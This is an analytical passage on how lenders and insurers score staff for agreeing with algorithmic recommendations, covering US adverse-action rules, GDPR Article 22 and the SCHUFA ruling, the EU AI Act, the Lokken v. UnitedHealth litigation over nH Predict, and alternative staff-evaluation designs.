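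The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement, and its rule for them comes close to identifying who decided. The lender must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If the lender refuses someone because of the score, the reasons must be factors in the score. If the applicant passes the score but an underwriter refuses the application (a high-side override), the reasons must be factors the underwriter considered.

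An agreement target can make the stated reason for refusing credit misleading. Suppose a model recommends declining an application because of missed payments. The underwriter accepts that an illness explains them, but declines the application anyway to protect her agreement score. A notice citing missed payments would correctly state why the applicant failed the model's assessment, but it would misrepresent the underwriter's judgement, because she had decided that the missed payments should not count. The model's assessment determined the outcome, and her review had no effect on it.

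An applicant would learn none of this from the notice, and a lender that follows the commentary has no evident duty to mention its staff targets. The OCC wants a bank's self-reviews to check, among other things, whether the stated reasons rest on facts the decision-maker relied on at the time. An examiner could therefore notice, and reasonably question, a file in which a note accepts the applicant's explanation but the lender then refuses the application for missed payments.

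The CFPB has changed its guidance on adverse action notices without changing the duty itself. Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) describes a circular confirming that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) reports that, under a second circular, lenders could rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample form only if the reasons they ticked were specific and were the principal reasons for the decision.

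The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the second among the withdrawn documents. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) stresses that the withdrawals did not change the statutes, the regulations or their official interpretations. None of the main changes to Regulation B that Cooley lists for 2026 concerns the duty to give reasons.

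Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a CFPB circular of 5 May 2026 which repeats that lenders using machine-learning models must give specific reasons for adverse action. The account comes from the head of a fraud-prevention company and is unconfirmed, but Regulation B requires specific reasons whether or not the circular exists.

### When the score is the decision

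European data protection law more directly addresses who made a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

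Since the EU Court of Justice's December 2023 judgment in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender can less safely assume that Article 22 does not apply as long as an underwriter signs each refusal. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment obligations. A bank refused a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

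The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused almost all loan applications from consumers with an insufficient score. The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank usually could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

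In February 2025 the Court added, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that people subject to such a decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused someone a contract after an automated credit check.

### Whether an agreement target is evidence

SCHUFA did not involve staff targets, so how a court would treat one is open to argument. A target arguably helps to show strong reliance on the score, because human involvement can make a difference only when an underwriter disagrees with the score, and the target pushes her to follow it in those cases. A lender that sets a target of 98% has also put in writing how often it wants staff to follow the score. EU data protection authorities have advised since 2017 that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the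 person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Cutting an underwriter's bonus for changing decisions reduces the authority she has in practice, even if her job description gives her full authority.

A target for how often staff agree with a score may not change their decisions. Staff may agree with the score for their own reasons. Before Allegheny County had a model, its staff's decisions already matched what the model would have recommended in most cases. A target of 80% agreement might not restrict underwriters who would have agreed with 90% of recommendations anyway. A target also has little effect if managers never enforce it.

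Overall agreement is also not quite the right measure, because the finding in SCHUFA concerned what happened to people with low scores. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications, with 800 recommended for approval and 200 for decline based on the score.

| | High-side overrides | Low-side overrides | Overall agreement | Refused after "decline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 48 | 2 | 95% | 99% |
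| Second lender | 0 | 50 | 95% | 75% |

Both lenders would meet a 95% target. At the first, a low score nearly always leads to refusal, much as it did in the SCHUFA case. At the second, one in four applicants with a low score gets a loan after a person reviews the file, so it is much harder to argue that the score determined the outcome.

An agreement target is therefore relevant evidence, but a weak basis for a case by itself. It would be stronger evidence if it penalised low-side overrides, was set above the lender's previous agreement rate, and was followed by a fall in low-side overrides. Files in which the underwriter's notes support approval but the decision was "decline" would be better evidence still.

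The Court's reasoning about outside agencies is unnecessary when a lender builds its own model, because the lender both calculates the score and refuses the loan. The dispute would be about whether its underwriters had any real involvement in the decision. If they did not, the lender would need an exception under Article 22 and would usually have to offer human intervention. This would do little to protect the applicant if the reviewer had the same target for agreeing with the model as the underwriter who refused the loan.

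### Human oversight in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act adds a duty to organise human oversight, whether or not a decision is fully automated. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, remain aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that builds its own model has both sets of duties.

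The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

An agreement measure does not remove the override button, so it would not obviously breach Article 14. It is more likely to be a problem under Article 26, because it is hard to say that an underwriter has the authority to reverse a recommendation if she can expect a poor appraisal for doing so. However, the Act has no rule on how employers score the people who carry out the oversight. The danger it names is automation bias, which is a different problem from deference. Training can make underwriters more aware of automation bias, but it will not help one who already knows that the recommendation is wrong and is afraid to say so.

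The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the country's version of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which includes credit scoring. The Act lets companies make such decisions more freely than the GDPR does, except where they use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decisions and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can also specify by regulation which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

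The agreement rate alone cannot show whether an underwriter was meaningfully involved. One who reads the files and finds no good reason to disagree is meaningfully involved, but she can have the same agreement rate as someone who clicks through without reading. An underwriter who thinks that four refusals are wrong but defers because of her target is harder to judge. She seems not to have been meaningfully involved in those refusals, because her conclusions had no effect on them, although a lender could point to the time she spent and her formal power to override. A court would need to see the target and how managers enforced it to distinguish her from a colleague who agreed with the refusals.

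Under both EU and UK rules, a lender that can show a person was genuinely involved in a decision avoids the specific duties that apply to fully automated decisions. This creates a perverse incentive, because the lender benefits from having a person in the process and may also benefit if that person rarely disagrees with the algorithm.

### Blame and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to the failure can end up taking the blame, even if they had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

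Elish's main examples are accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel led operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand in those conditions, lost control. She argues that public accounts of both accidents focused on human error and gave less attention to how the system's design had contributed to it.

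An underwriter scored on how often she agrees with the algorithm is in a similar position if she is formally responsible for refusals she had little freedom to avoid. When an applicant complains, the lender can reply that an experienced member of staff reviewed the file. The file contains her name, but probably doesn't identify the manager who set the target or the committee that chose the cut-off.

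The comparison is limited because the underwriter is unlikely to bear the legal consequences of a bad refusal. The US duty to give reasons falls on the lender, and the GDPR's duties fall on the company that controls the data. Following the model may also protect her from blame inside the company, as Albright suggested it did for Kentucky's judges. The crumple zone in lending may therefore mainly affect staff who override the model. When staff accept a mistaken recommendation, the greater danger is that nobody is held responsible.

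Elish's argument should not excuse everyone who works with a model. An underwriter who makes exceptions only for applicants of her own race is using discretion she really has, and she deserves the blame for those decisions.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that they share an untested assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. The research he reviewed suggests that people mostly cannot. The policies then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable, since agencies and vendors can point to the person who is supposed to be watching it.

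On this view, abolishing agreement targets would not be enough. Dell'Acqua's recruiters checked less as the recommendations they received improved, although nobody rewarded them for agreeing. An underwriter completely free to override the model might still miss most of its errors or introduce more of her own.

The lending evidence partly counters Green's criticism. Suppliers on the Credit2B platform saw fewer late payments when they could easily adjust the model's credit lines, and the loan evaluators studied by Wang and colleagues made better overrides when they could see the reasons for the model's recommendations. People can improve on a model when they have private information or a good view of how it reached its recommendation. Green's criticism applies more strongly when staff see only the recommendation and the data behind it, because they can then add only their own judgement of the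 same facts.

A different reply is that having a person in the process is useful for more than catching errors. An applicant with a doctor's letter needs somebody to receive it and act on it. Green does not propose removing people from decisions, but he wants institutions to be responsible for showing that their arrangements work. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that its form of human oversight works as intended, and submit both to public review before going ahead.

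His proposal concerns governments, and a private lender has no public vote to seek. A bank supervisor could still ask for the same kind of evidence by requiring lenders to test underwriters on old applications, with and without their normal targets. If underwriters noticed the model's wrongly recommended refusals in an anonymous exercise but followed them when their scores depended on agreeing with the model, whoever set the target would be responsible for those refusals.

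## Insurance: legal responsibility when staff are held to a model

An insured patient, unlike a refused loan applicant, has a contract with the company that made the decision. If the contract promised that clinicians would decide on care, the patient can ask a court whether they did. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit over naviHealth's use of nH Predict, now depends on that question, and how naviHealth scored its staff may help answer it.

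### A promise about who decides

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. A lawsuit in the name of his estate and other patients began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 against UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth.

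In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides state law on questions such as whether a patient was entitled to more care. Two claims survive. One is that the defendants broke the contract, and the other is that they violated the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other side of what the contract promised. Both depend on the insurer's plan documents, above all the statement that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive" according to whether the care is appropriate and covered.

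naviHealth's case managers and physician reviewers are all clinicians, so if the promise concerns only who decides, naviHealth may have kept it even if every case manager copied nH Predict's date. But the sentence also gives the grounds for the decision. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient needs five more days, and doesn't ask for them because of her 1% target. She is a clinician, but she has not acted on her view of what care is appropriate. An agreement measure is better evidence for this second kind of breach than for the first.

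The wording closely follows a statement that the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits American health plans, expects insurers to give to staff and members. In the same statement, the insurer says it does not reward people for denials or use financial incentives that encourage too little care. An insurer that includes those lines in its plan documents has also made a promise about incentives.

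### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth Group set out its position in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (February 2026), with sworn statements from its managers. The company says a case manager may approve more days in a nursing home but may not deny them. If she cannot establish that a stay meets Medicare's criteria, she refers it to a physician, who reviews the patient's records and decides without relying on nH Predict. There are about 122 physicians, compared with about 1,500 case managers for stays already under way and 460 reviewers for requests made before care begins.

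UnitedHealth argued that case managers' performance measures were irrelevant because only physicians deny care, and a nurse's target cannot show that a physician relied on nH Predict. The company also agreed to produce documents showing that physicians' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

This is a reasonable answer to the accusation that software denied care by itself. It is a weaker answer to concerns about the effect of a target, because the company itself says that case managers determine which patients the physicians review. Suppose 100 patients reach a review date. On clinical grounds alone, their case managers would approve 80 and refer 20, and physicians would deny 12 of those. Case managers close to their limit might approve only 65 and refer 35. If the physicians denied only 5 of the extra 15, denials would still rise from 12 to 17. Physicians could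 have signed all 17 without looking at a prediction.

Some of those five denials might be correct, since a case manager can be too generous. But a case manager who has given up on an extension has little reason to record the facts that would support it.

nH Predict also affects when anyone asks whether a stay should end. UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that case managers use it to help set the dates for reviews, although they have the final say. From 2019 until May 2023, the reviewers who handled requests for nursing-home care also ran an nH Predict report when they referred a case to a physician. The company says that physicians never relied on these reports to deny care.

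Former case managers told Ross and Herman that naviHealth refused most of their requests for extra days, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets case managers approve stays themselves. The sworn statements describe roles in 2026, so the process may have changed. Case managers may also have had the power to approve stays while their supervisors discouraged them from using it.

### The order of 9 March 2026

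The plaintiffs asked the court to make UnitedHealth hand over documents on its staff, software and finances. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, who manages the case before trial, granted part of the request (*Order*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Performance, pay and discipline records for post-acute care coordinators (the case managers) and medical directors (the physicians), back to November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
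| nH Predict | Documents on its purpose, design and use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules and source code |
| Finances | Projected savings on post-acute care from buying naviHealth | The value, revenue and profits of UnitedHealth's businesses |
| Oversight | Reviews of nH Predict by the company's AI Review Board, and government investigations of its use | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |

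UnitedHealth had cited a 2021 ruling in which a court refused to open personnel files. The plaintiff there argued that bad performance reviews had pushed employees to act improperly to improve their figures, which the court found "too remote and speculative". Elkins agreed that the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case had not justified a search of every employee's disciplinary record. But she found the records of the people who made recommendations on post-acute care directly relevant.

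A discovery order decides which documents are relevant enough to hand over but does not decide liability. Elkins did not rule on whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, calling that an argument for later in the case.

She chose 2017 as the starting point so that the plaintiffs could look for changes in incentives, discipline and denials around July 2019, when naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* likewise treats the earlier records as a baseline. naviHealth's records are an imperfect baseline because it was already using nH Predict for other insurers, so its 2018 staff records would show how it managed staff for different customers, not how staff worked without a model. UnitedHealthcare's own policies on nursing-home claims, which the order covers from January 2017,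 should allow a cleaner comparison.

The discipline records may also reveal little. A human-resources director at UnitedHealth said under oath that personnel databases generally leave out managers' notes and informal reprimands, and record a dismissal with a broad code such as "involuntary". A file might therefore show that naviHealth dismissed a case manager, but not that she had missed her length-of-stay target. Performance criteria and monthly results would probably reveal more.

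Elkins also ordered UnitedHealth to disclose the names and contact details of the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients. This could be the most useful part of the order, because the plaintiffs can ask these staff how the target affected them. If the 300 patients are representative, these staff are a much broader group than the former employees who spoke to Ross and Herman.

A potentially useful comparison with denials at rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals is missing. naviHealth also reviewed requests for these facilities, but without using nH Predict. If denials had risen equally there, general cost pressure would be a better explanation than the model or the target. Elkins excluded those facilities' policies because the remaining claims concern nH Predict.

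*AI in insurance coverage decisions*, by the lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026), links the scope of discovery to the insurer's contractual promises. An insurer could therefore reduce its exposure by promising less, perhaps by telling members that clinicians decide with the help of predictive software. That would weaken a future contract claim without changing how anyone scores the clinicians.

### The position in September 2026

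UnitedHealth first had until 29 April to comply, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. It needed more time to collect records going back nearly nine years, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave it until 20 May to finish producing the discipline records (*Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026).

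The parties have since argued about damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that members overpaid because their premiums covered a claims review they did not get. Suppose a member paid $40 a month for a plan that would have been worth $36 without the promised review. Under this theory, she would be owed $4 a month whether or not her own denial was correct. The theory suits evidence such as a staff target, which applied to many patients at once but may not explain any particular decision. As an alternative, the plaintiffs seek compensation for breaches of the plan's terms.

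UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine against the overpayment theory. The doctrine generally prevents customers from claiming that a regulator-approved price was too high. The plaintiffs cite a 2023 ruling in which the same court held that the doctrine did not protect an insurer that had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. UnitedHealth's defence could therefore depend partly on what it told Medicare about its claims reviews.

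On 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed the company to add this defence and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She did not decide whether the defence would succeed. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask for class certification, which would let them represent the other patients, and the case must be ready for trial by 6 December 2027. Those dates may change because Elkins also asked for proposals on extending other deadlines.

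In a similar lawsuit, *Barrows v. Humana*, Humana's response on class certification is due on 13 January 2027 under the *Scheduling Order* (2026).

### Who could have known, and who could have acted

The two surviving claims concern the company's promises, so the court does not need to divide responsibility among staff. A fair division would depend on what each person knew and what they could change.

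| | Could have known | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Case manager | The patient's condition, the prediction and her own target | Her recommendation and what she wrote in the file |
| Physician | The records in the file and Medicare's criteria | The decision, in cases that reached a physician |
| Manager who set the target | Results, extensions and appeals across a team | The target and the penalties for missing it |
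| Insurer | Denials and reversals across all its members | The contractor's terms and the plan documents |
| Model's supplier | How far predictions missed, and for which patients | The model and the warnings that came with it |

The case manager usually knew most about the patient, but she could lose her job for disagreeing. She still bears some responsibility if she leaves out facts that the physician needs. The physician had more power but knew less about the patient. Lack of information is a poor excuse for a physician who didn't read the notes, as apparently happened with some patients on intravenous antibiotics in 2021, but a better one for a physician whose file omitted the stairs at the patient's home.

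Managers and the insurer could see patterns that individual case managers could not. The Lokken complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would learn whether the other 9,980 were right. The widely repeated "90% error rate" for nH Predict therefore describes only the appealed denials, which are a tiny and unusual group.

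Reversals are also weak evidence about the model itself. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found insurers overturned 97% of appealed nursing-home denials processed by naviHealth, compared with about 95% of all appealed nursing-home denials. A rate that high should have led insurers to examine how they reviewed these stays, but the small difference gives them much less reason to blame nH Predict in particular.

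A supplier that only sells software may not know how its customers score their staff. naviHealth knew because it set the target itself. In Allstate's case, the supplier and the employer were separate companies, and Allstate had more control than CSC, the supplier, over any pressure on staff to agree with Colossus.

American law puts most of the liability on companies. In 2019 Washington's highest court, in *Keodalah v. Allstate*, refused to let an injured driver sue the insurer's adjuster personally for bad faith, although some other states allow certain claims against adjusters. Unlike the managers who set targets, physicians also have a professional licence at risk. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board could review the decision of an insurer's medical director not to approve surgery that the patient's doctors had recommended.

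A Medicare Advantage insurer also remains responsible to the government for work it gives to a contractor, so UnitedHealthcare could not satisfy Medicare's rules just by showing that naviHealth, rather than its own staff, had reviewed a stay.

### Medicare's rules on individual decisions

Since January 2024, federal rules have expressly required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. Before an insurer denies care on medical grounds, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the case. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage on that prediction alone.

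These rules cover the grounds for a decision and who makes it, but not how an employer scores that person. A target could still be useful evidence, because if staff lost pay for letting care run past the date nH Predict gave, CMS could reasonably ask whether they were considering the individual patient. CMS proposed more rules on AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024 but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

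The 2024 rules do little to help the Lokken plaintiffs. Their denials ran from 2022 to March 2024, so most came before the rules applied, and their surviving claims concern the contract rather than Medicare's requirements. A patient who thinks an insurer broke those requirements normally has to appeal through Medicare's process.

Medicare Advantage's rule on financial incentives forbids paying physicians or medical groups to limit a particular patient's necessary care. But it applies to doctors who provide care, so it would not obviously cover a target set for a nurse at a claims contractor.

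Federal rules for other kinds of insurance come closer. Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, bars its private insurers from paying reviewers in ways that encourage them to deny, limit or discontinue necessary care. In employer health plans, hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal must not depend on how likely someone is to support a denial.

An employer could argue that a two-sided agreement measure complies with both rules, because staff lose marks for departing from the model in either direction. That argument would be harder to make for naviHealth's target, which was only an upper limit.

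### State laws on clinicians' decisions

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny or change care because it is not medically necessary. Software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, may not base its determination solely on group data, and must not "supplant" a clinician's decision-making. The law does not mention staff targets. A patient or regulator could argue that paying reviewers to match software lets the software replace their judgement, but the insurer could answer that a licensed professional considered every case.

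Other states passed related laws in 2025:

- Texas forbids an automated system to make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly".
- Maryland bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care, and requires them to use individual clinical information.
- Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, prevents insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds.
- Arizona's, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

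Arizona's wording is the most relevant to measures of staff agreement with a model. A medical director whose bonus depends on matching a model is hardly judging independently. But the law applies to the medical director, so a target for the nurses who prepare the files could influence decisions without compromising the director's independence. Nebraska's "sole basis" test is much easier to satisfy because an insurer need only point to some other reason in the file.

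State laws of this kind generally do not govern Medicare Advantage, for the same reason that Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims. They also usually do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills directly. A Californian with an ordinary insurance policy may therefore have a right to a clinician's decision under state law, while her grandmother on Medicare Advantage has that right only under federal rules.

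### Insurance regulators' guidance

In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI. About half the states have since issued it in some form. The bulletin says insurers should have a written programme for governing AI, test their systems and check any they buy from suppliers. It also says existing laws on unfair claims practices still apply when insurers use software.

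The bulletin does not mention scoring staff on their agreement with a model, but it lets insurers adjust their controls according to several factors, including how far people are involved in the final decision. An insurer might therefore justify lighter controls by citing its adjusters' involvement, while rewarding those adjusters for following the model. A regulator could guard against this by asking how the insurer measures adjusters' performance, as well as asking for its organisation chart.

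Targets could also matter under unfair-claims laws. The NAIC's model law forbids refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation, but a regulator must generally show that the violation was deliberate or part of a general business practice. A written target for every adjuster is much better evidence of a general practice than one adjuster's carelessness, though the regulator would still have to show that the target led staff to skip investigations.

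The 2010 agreement that barred Allstate from certain Colossus incentives shows that regulators can deal with staff incentives directly, but it applied to only one company and has expired.

### Life and health insurance in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance are high-risk. From December 2027, the Act's human-oversight duty will apply when an underwriter uses a model to decide whether to offer life insurance and at what premium. The category does not include claims handling, so a private insurer's equivalent of nH Predict would probably fall outside it if the insurer used the software only to decide when to stop paying for care. A program like Colossus, used for motor claims, would probably fall outside it too.

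Claimants would still have the GDPR's protection against decisions based solely on automated processing, and the SCHUFA reasoning could help them if staff nearly always followed a model. In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority issued an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems outside the high-risk and prohibited categories. The authority expects human oversight in proportion to the risk, but the opinion sets no rules for scoring the people who provide it.

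The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive forbids insurers to pay staff or judge their performance in ways that conflict with the duty to act in customers' best interests. This rule would be a natural basis for challenging a target for how often staff agree with a model, but the directive covers selling insurance and excludes an insurer's professional management of claims. An employee therefore has more protection from harmful targets when selling a health policy than when deciding claims under it.

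### Using a target as evidence

In a contract case, a target is most useful as evidence when the insurer promised to decide on particular grounds. The patient would need to show that the target applied to the person who handled the claim, that managers enforced it, and that it affected the decision. A case manager's note recommending five more days, followed by a message from her supervisor about the 1% limit, would support all three points. A match between nH Predict's date and the end of coverage would be much weaker evidence, because nH Predict also helps to set the review date.

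Bad faith is a separate claim in many states. Definitions vary, but it usually requires an insurer to have acted unreasonably, and often knowingly or recklessly, in handling a claim. In *Zilisch v. State Farm* (2000), the Arizona Supreme Court held that a jury could find bad faith after hearing evidence that State Farm had set arbitrary goals for reducing payments and based claims staff's salaries and bonuses partly on how much they paid out. A target for agreement with a model resembles those goals if the model's figures are deliberately low. If management tuned the model honestly to recent settlements, the insurer has a better defence, because it can say it wanted to pay similar amounts for similar claims.

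In response to the good-faith claim in Lokken, UnitedHealth argues more broadly that trying to increase profit is normal business activity and does not by itself show bad faith. On this view, showing that a target saved money would not be enough. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case with evidence that managers knew patients needed longer stays and enforced the target anyway.

A target may be especially damaging when an insurer defends its own customer. Suppose a driver has $50,000 of liability cover, and the person he injured offers to settle for that amount. Colossus recommends no more than $38,000, and the adjuster refuses the offer because her performance appraisal depends on staying within its range. If a jury then awards $120,000, the driver personally owes the remaining $70,000. Many states make the insurer pay the excess if it unreasonably refused to settle, and the adjuster's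 target would help to explain why she refused.

An injured person often has a weaker claim against the driver's insurer than the driver does, because the injured person has no contract with it. Many states do not let such claimants sue the insurer for bad faith. They can reject a low offer and sue the driver, but they may never learn that the adjuster had a target.

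## Ways of scoring staff that allow for justified disagreement

An employer that drops an agreement measure still needs to know whose decisions are good. In the 1,000-case example, B's overrides were right 70% of the time and C's 30% of the time, but their agreement rates were identical. A better measure would distinguish B from C without making either afraid to disagree. It would also count the mistakes that A made by following the model every time.

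| Design | What it needs | What it shows | How staff could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring by later outcomes | Time, similar caseloads and some test loans | Whether approved borrowers repaid | Refuse anyone doubtful |
| Recording a decision before showing the recommendation | A first answer that staff can't edit, and more time per case | What staff think unaided, and when they change their minds | Guess the model's answer |
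| Blind review of a sample | Skilled reviewers and complete files | Which overrides and agreements were sound | Write the file to suit the decision |
| Measuring what adjustments add | A number that later events can check | Whether changes reduced the model's error | Make only small, safe changes |
| Using overrides only to check the model | Written reasons, and someone to act on them | Recurring faults in the model | Little to gain, though reasons may be careless |

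### Waiting for outcomes

An underwriter scored on defaults can protect her score by refusing doubtful applicants, since the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. She can also delay a recorded default by agreeing to a payment holiday. If the lender counts a default once payment is 90 days overdue, a holiday agreed on day 80 keeps the loan out of her figures for the time being.

To judge refusals, the lender has to make some of the loans its staff turned down. Suppose it lends to 100 refused applicants chosen at random, losing $6,000 on each default and earning $1,200 on each loan that is repaid. If 20 default, it loses $120,000 on them and earns $96,000 on the other 80, so the test costs $24,000.

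The result is also imprecise. If 20 of 100 test loans default, the 95% margin of error on the default rate is about 8 percentage points. These loans break even at a default rate of 16.7%, so the lender can't be confident that the refusals were right even as a group. With 20 underwriters, there are only five loans for each, too few to judge any of them. Several hundred test loans would let a lender check its cut-off or the general strictness of an office, but ranking individuals this way would be very expensive.

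### Deciding before the recommendation appears

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests asking staff to make several decisions before they see the algorithm's input, then comparing the two. Its consultation draft explains that people tend to fix on whatever they see first, so an early warning of "risk" affects how they read the rest of the file.

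If staff record an answer before seeing the recommendation, their employer can tell which agreements began as disagreements. Suppose an underwriter's first answer differs from the recommendation in 120 of 1,000 cases, and she switches to the recommendation in 60 of them. An ordinary record, which contains only the final decision, would not distinguish those 60 from cases where she had agreed all along. If a later review finds that 45 of the 60 switches were improvements, the model is helping her. If only 20 were, she is giving up sound judgements, and the employer should ask why.

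The underwriter's first answer also matters when an applicant challenges a refusal, because it shows what she thought of that file before she saw the recommendation.

Asking staff to decide before they see the recommendation fails if the employer scores their first answers on matching it, since staff may learn to predict the model, as BancaMia's committees apparently did. Staff with nothing at stake in the first answer may enter one carelessly, because they can change it a moment later. Deciding twice also takes time, so a lender might require it for only a random tenth of applications. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a similar periodic test of unaided decisions.

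### Reviewing a sample blind

An employer can get an answer sooner by asking an experienced colleague to decide a sample of closed files again. She should see the facts available at the time, but not the recommendation or the original decision. If she sees the decision and knows that it overrode the model, she can work out what the model recommended.

Notes can also reveal whether a decision was an override. If underwriters write up their telephone calls only when they override the recommendation, a long note probably means they overrode it. Staff therefore have to record the facts they gathered in every case, separately from their conclusions.

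Suppose the reviewer examines 50 of B's overrides and finds 35 of them right. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points, so B's true rate probably lies between 57% and 83%. If 15 of C's 50 are right, C's range is 17% to 43%. The two ranges do not overlap, and B's lies wholly above 50%, the point at which overrides start to improve on the model. Fifty files are too few for finer distinctions. Someone with 30 right out of 50 could have a true rate anywhere from 46% to 74%.

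Fifty loan results would be much less informative, because the default rates of good and bad underwriters may differ by only a few percentage points, while B and C differ by 40 points in how often their overrides are right.

The employer has to sample overrides separately. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs, and wants the sample to include both positive and negative results. A 10% sample of B's 1,000 files would contain only about ten overrides, and the margin of error would be 28 percentage points.

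### Why overrides alone are not enough

Reviewing only overrides, which are few and already marked, misses every mistake made by accepting a wrong recommendation. B made 110 mistakes in 1,000 cases, 30 by overriding correct recommendations and 80 by accepting wrong ones. A made 150, all by accepting wrong recommendations. A reviewer who checked only overrides would find 30 of B's mistakes and none of A's, even though A was less accurate.

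Staff would soon notice that an underwriter who copies the recommendation is never reviewed, while one who correctly overrides it may still get a bad mark from a mistaken reviewer. If reviewers record only faults, the review therefore discourages all overrides about equally, including correct ones.

Adding a point for each correct override and subtracting one for each wrong override largely removes this deterrent. A then scores 0, B scores +40 and C scores −40, which is how many more or fewer correct decisions each made than the model. An underwriter who thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong can expect to gain by overriding, though an especially anxious employee may still follow the model to be sure of scoring zero. If one kind of mistake costs the lender more than another, the points should reflect that.

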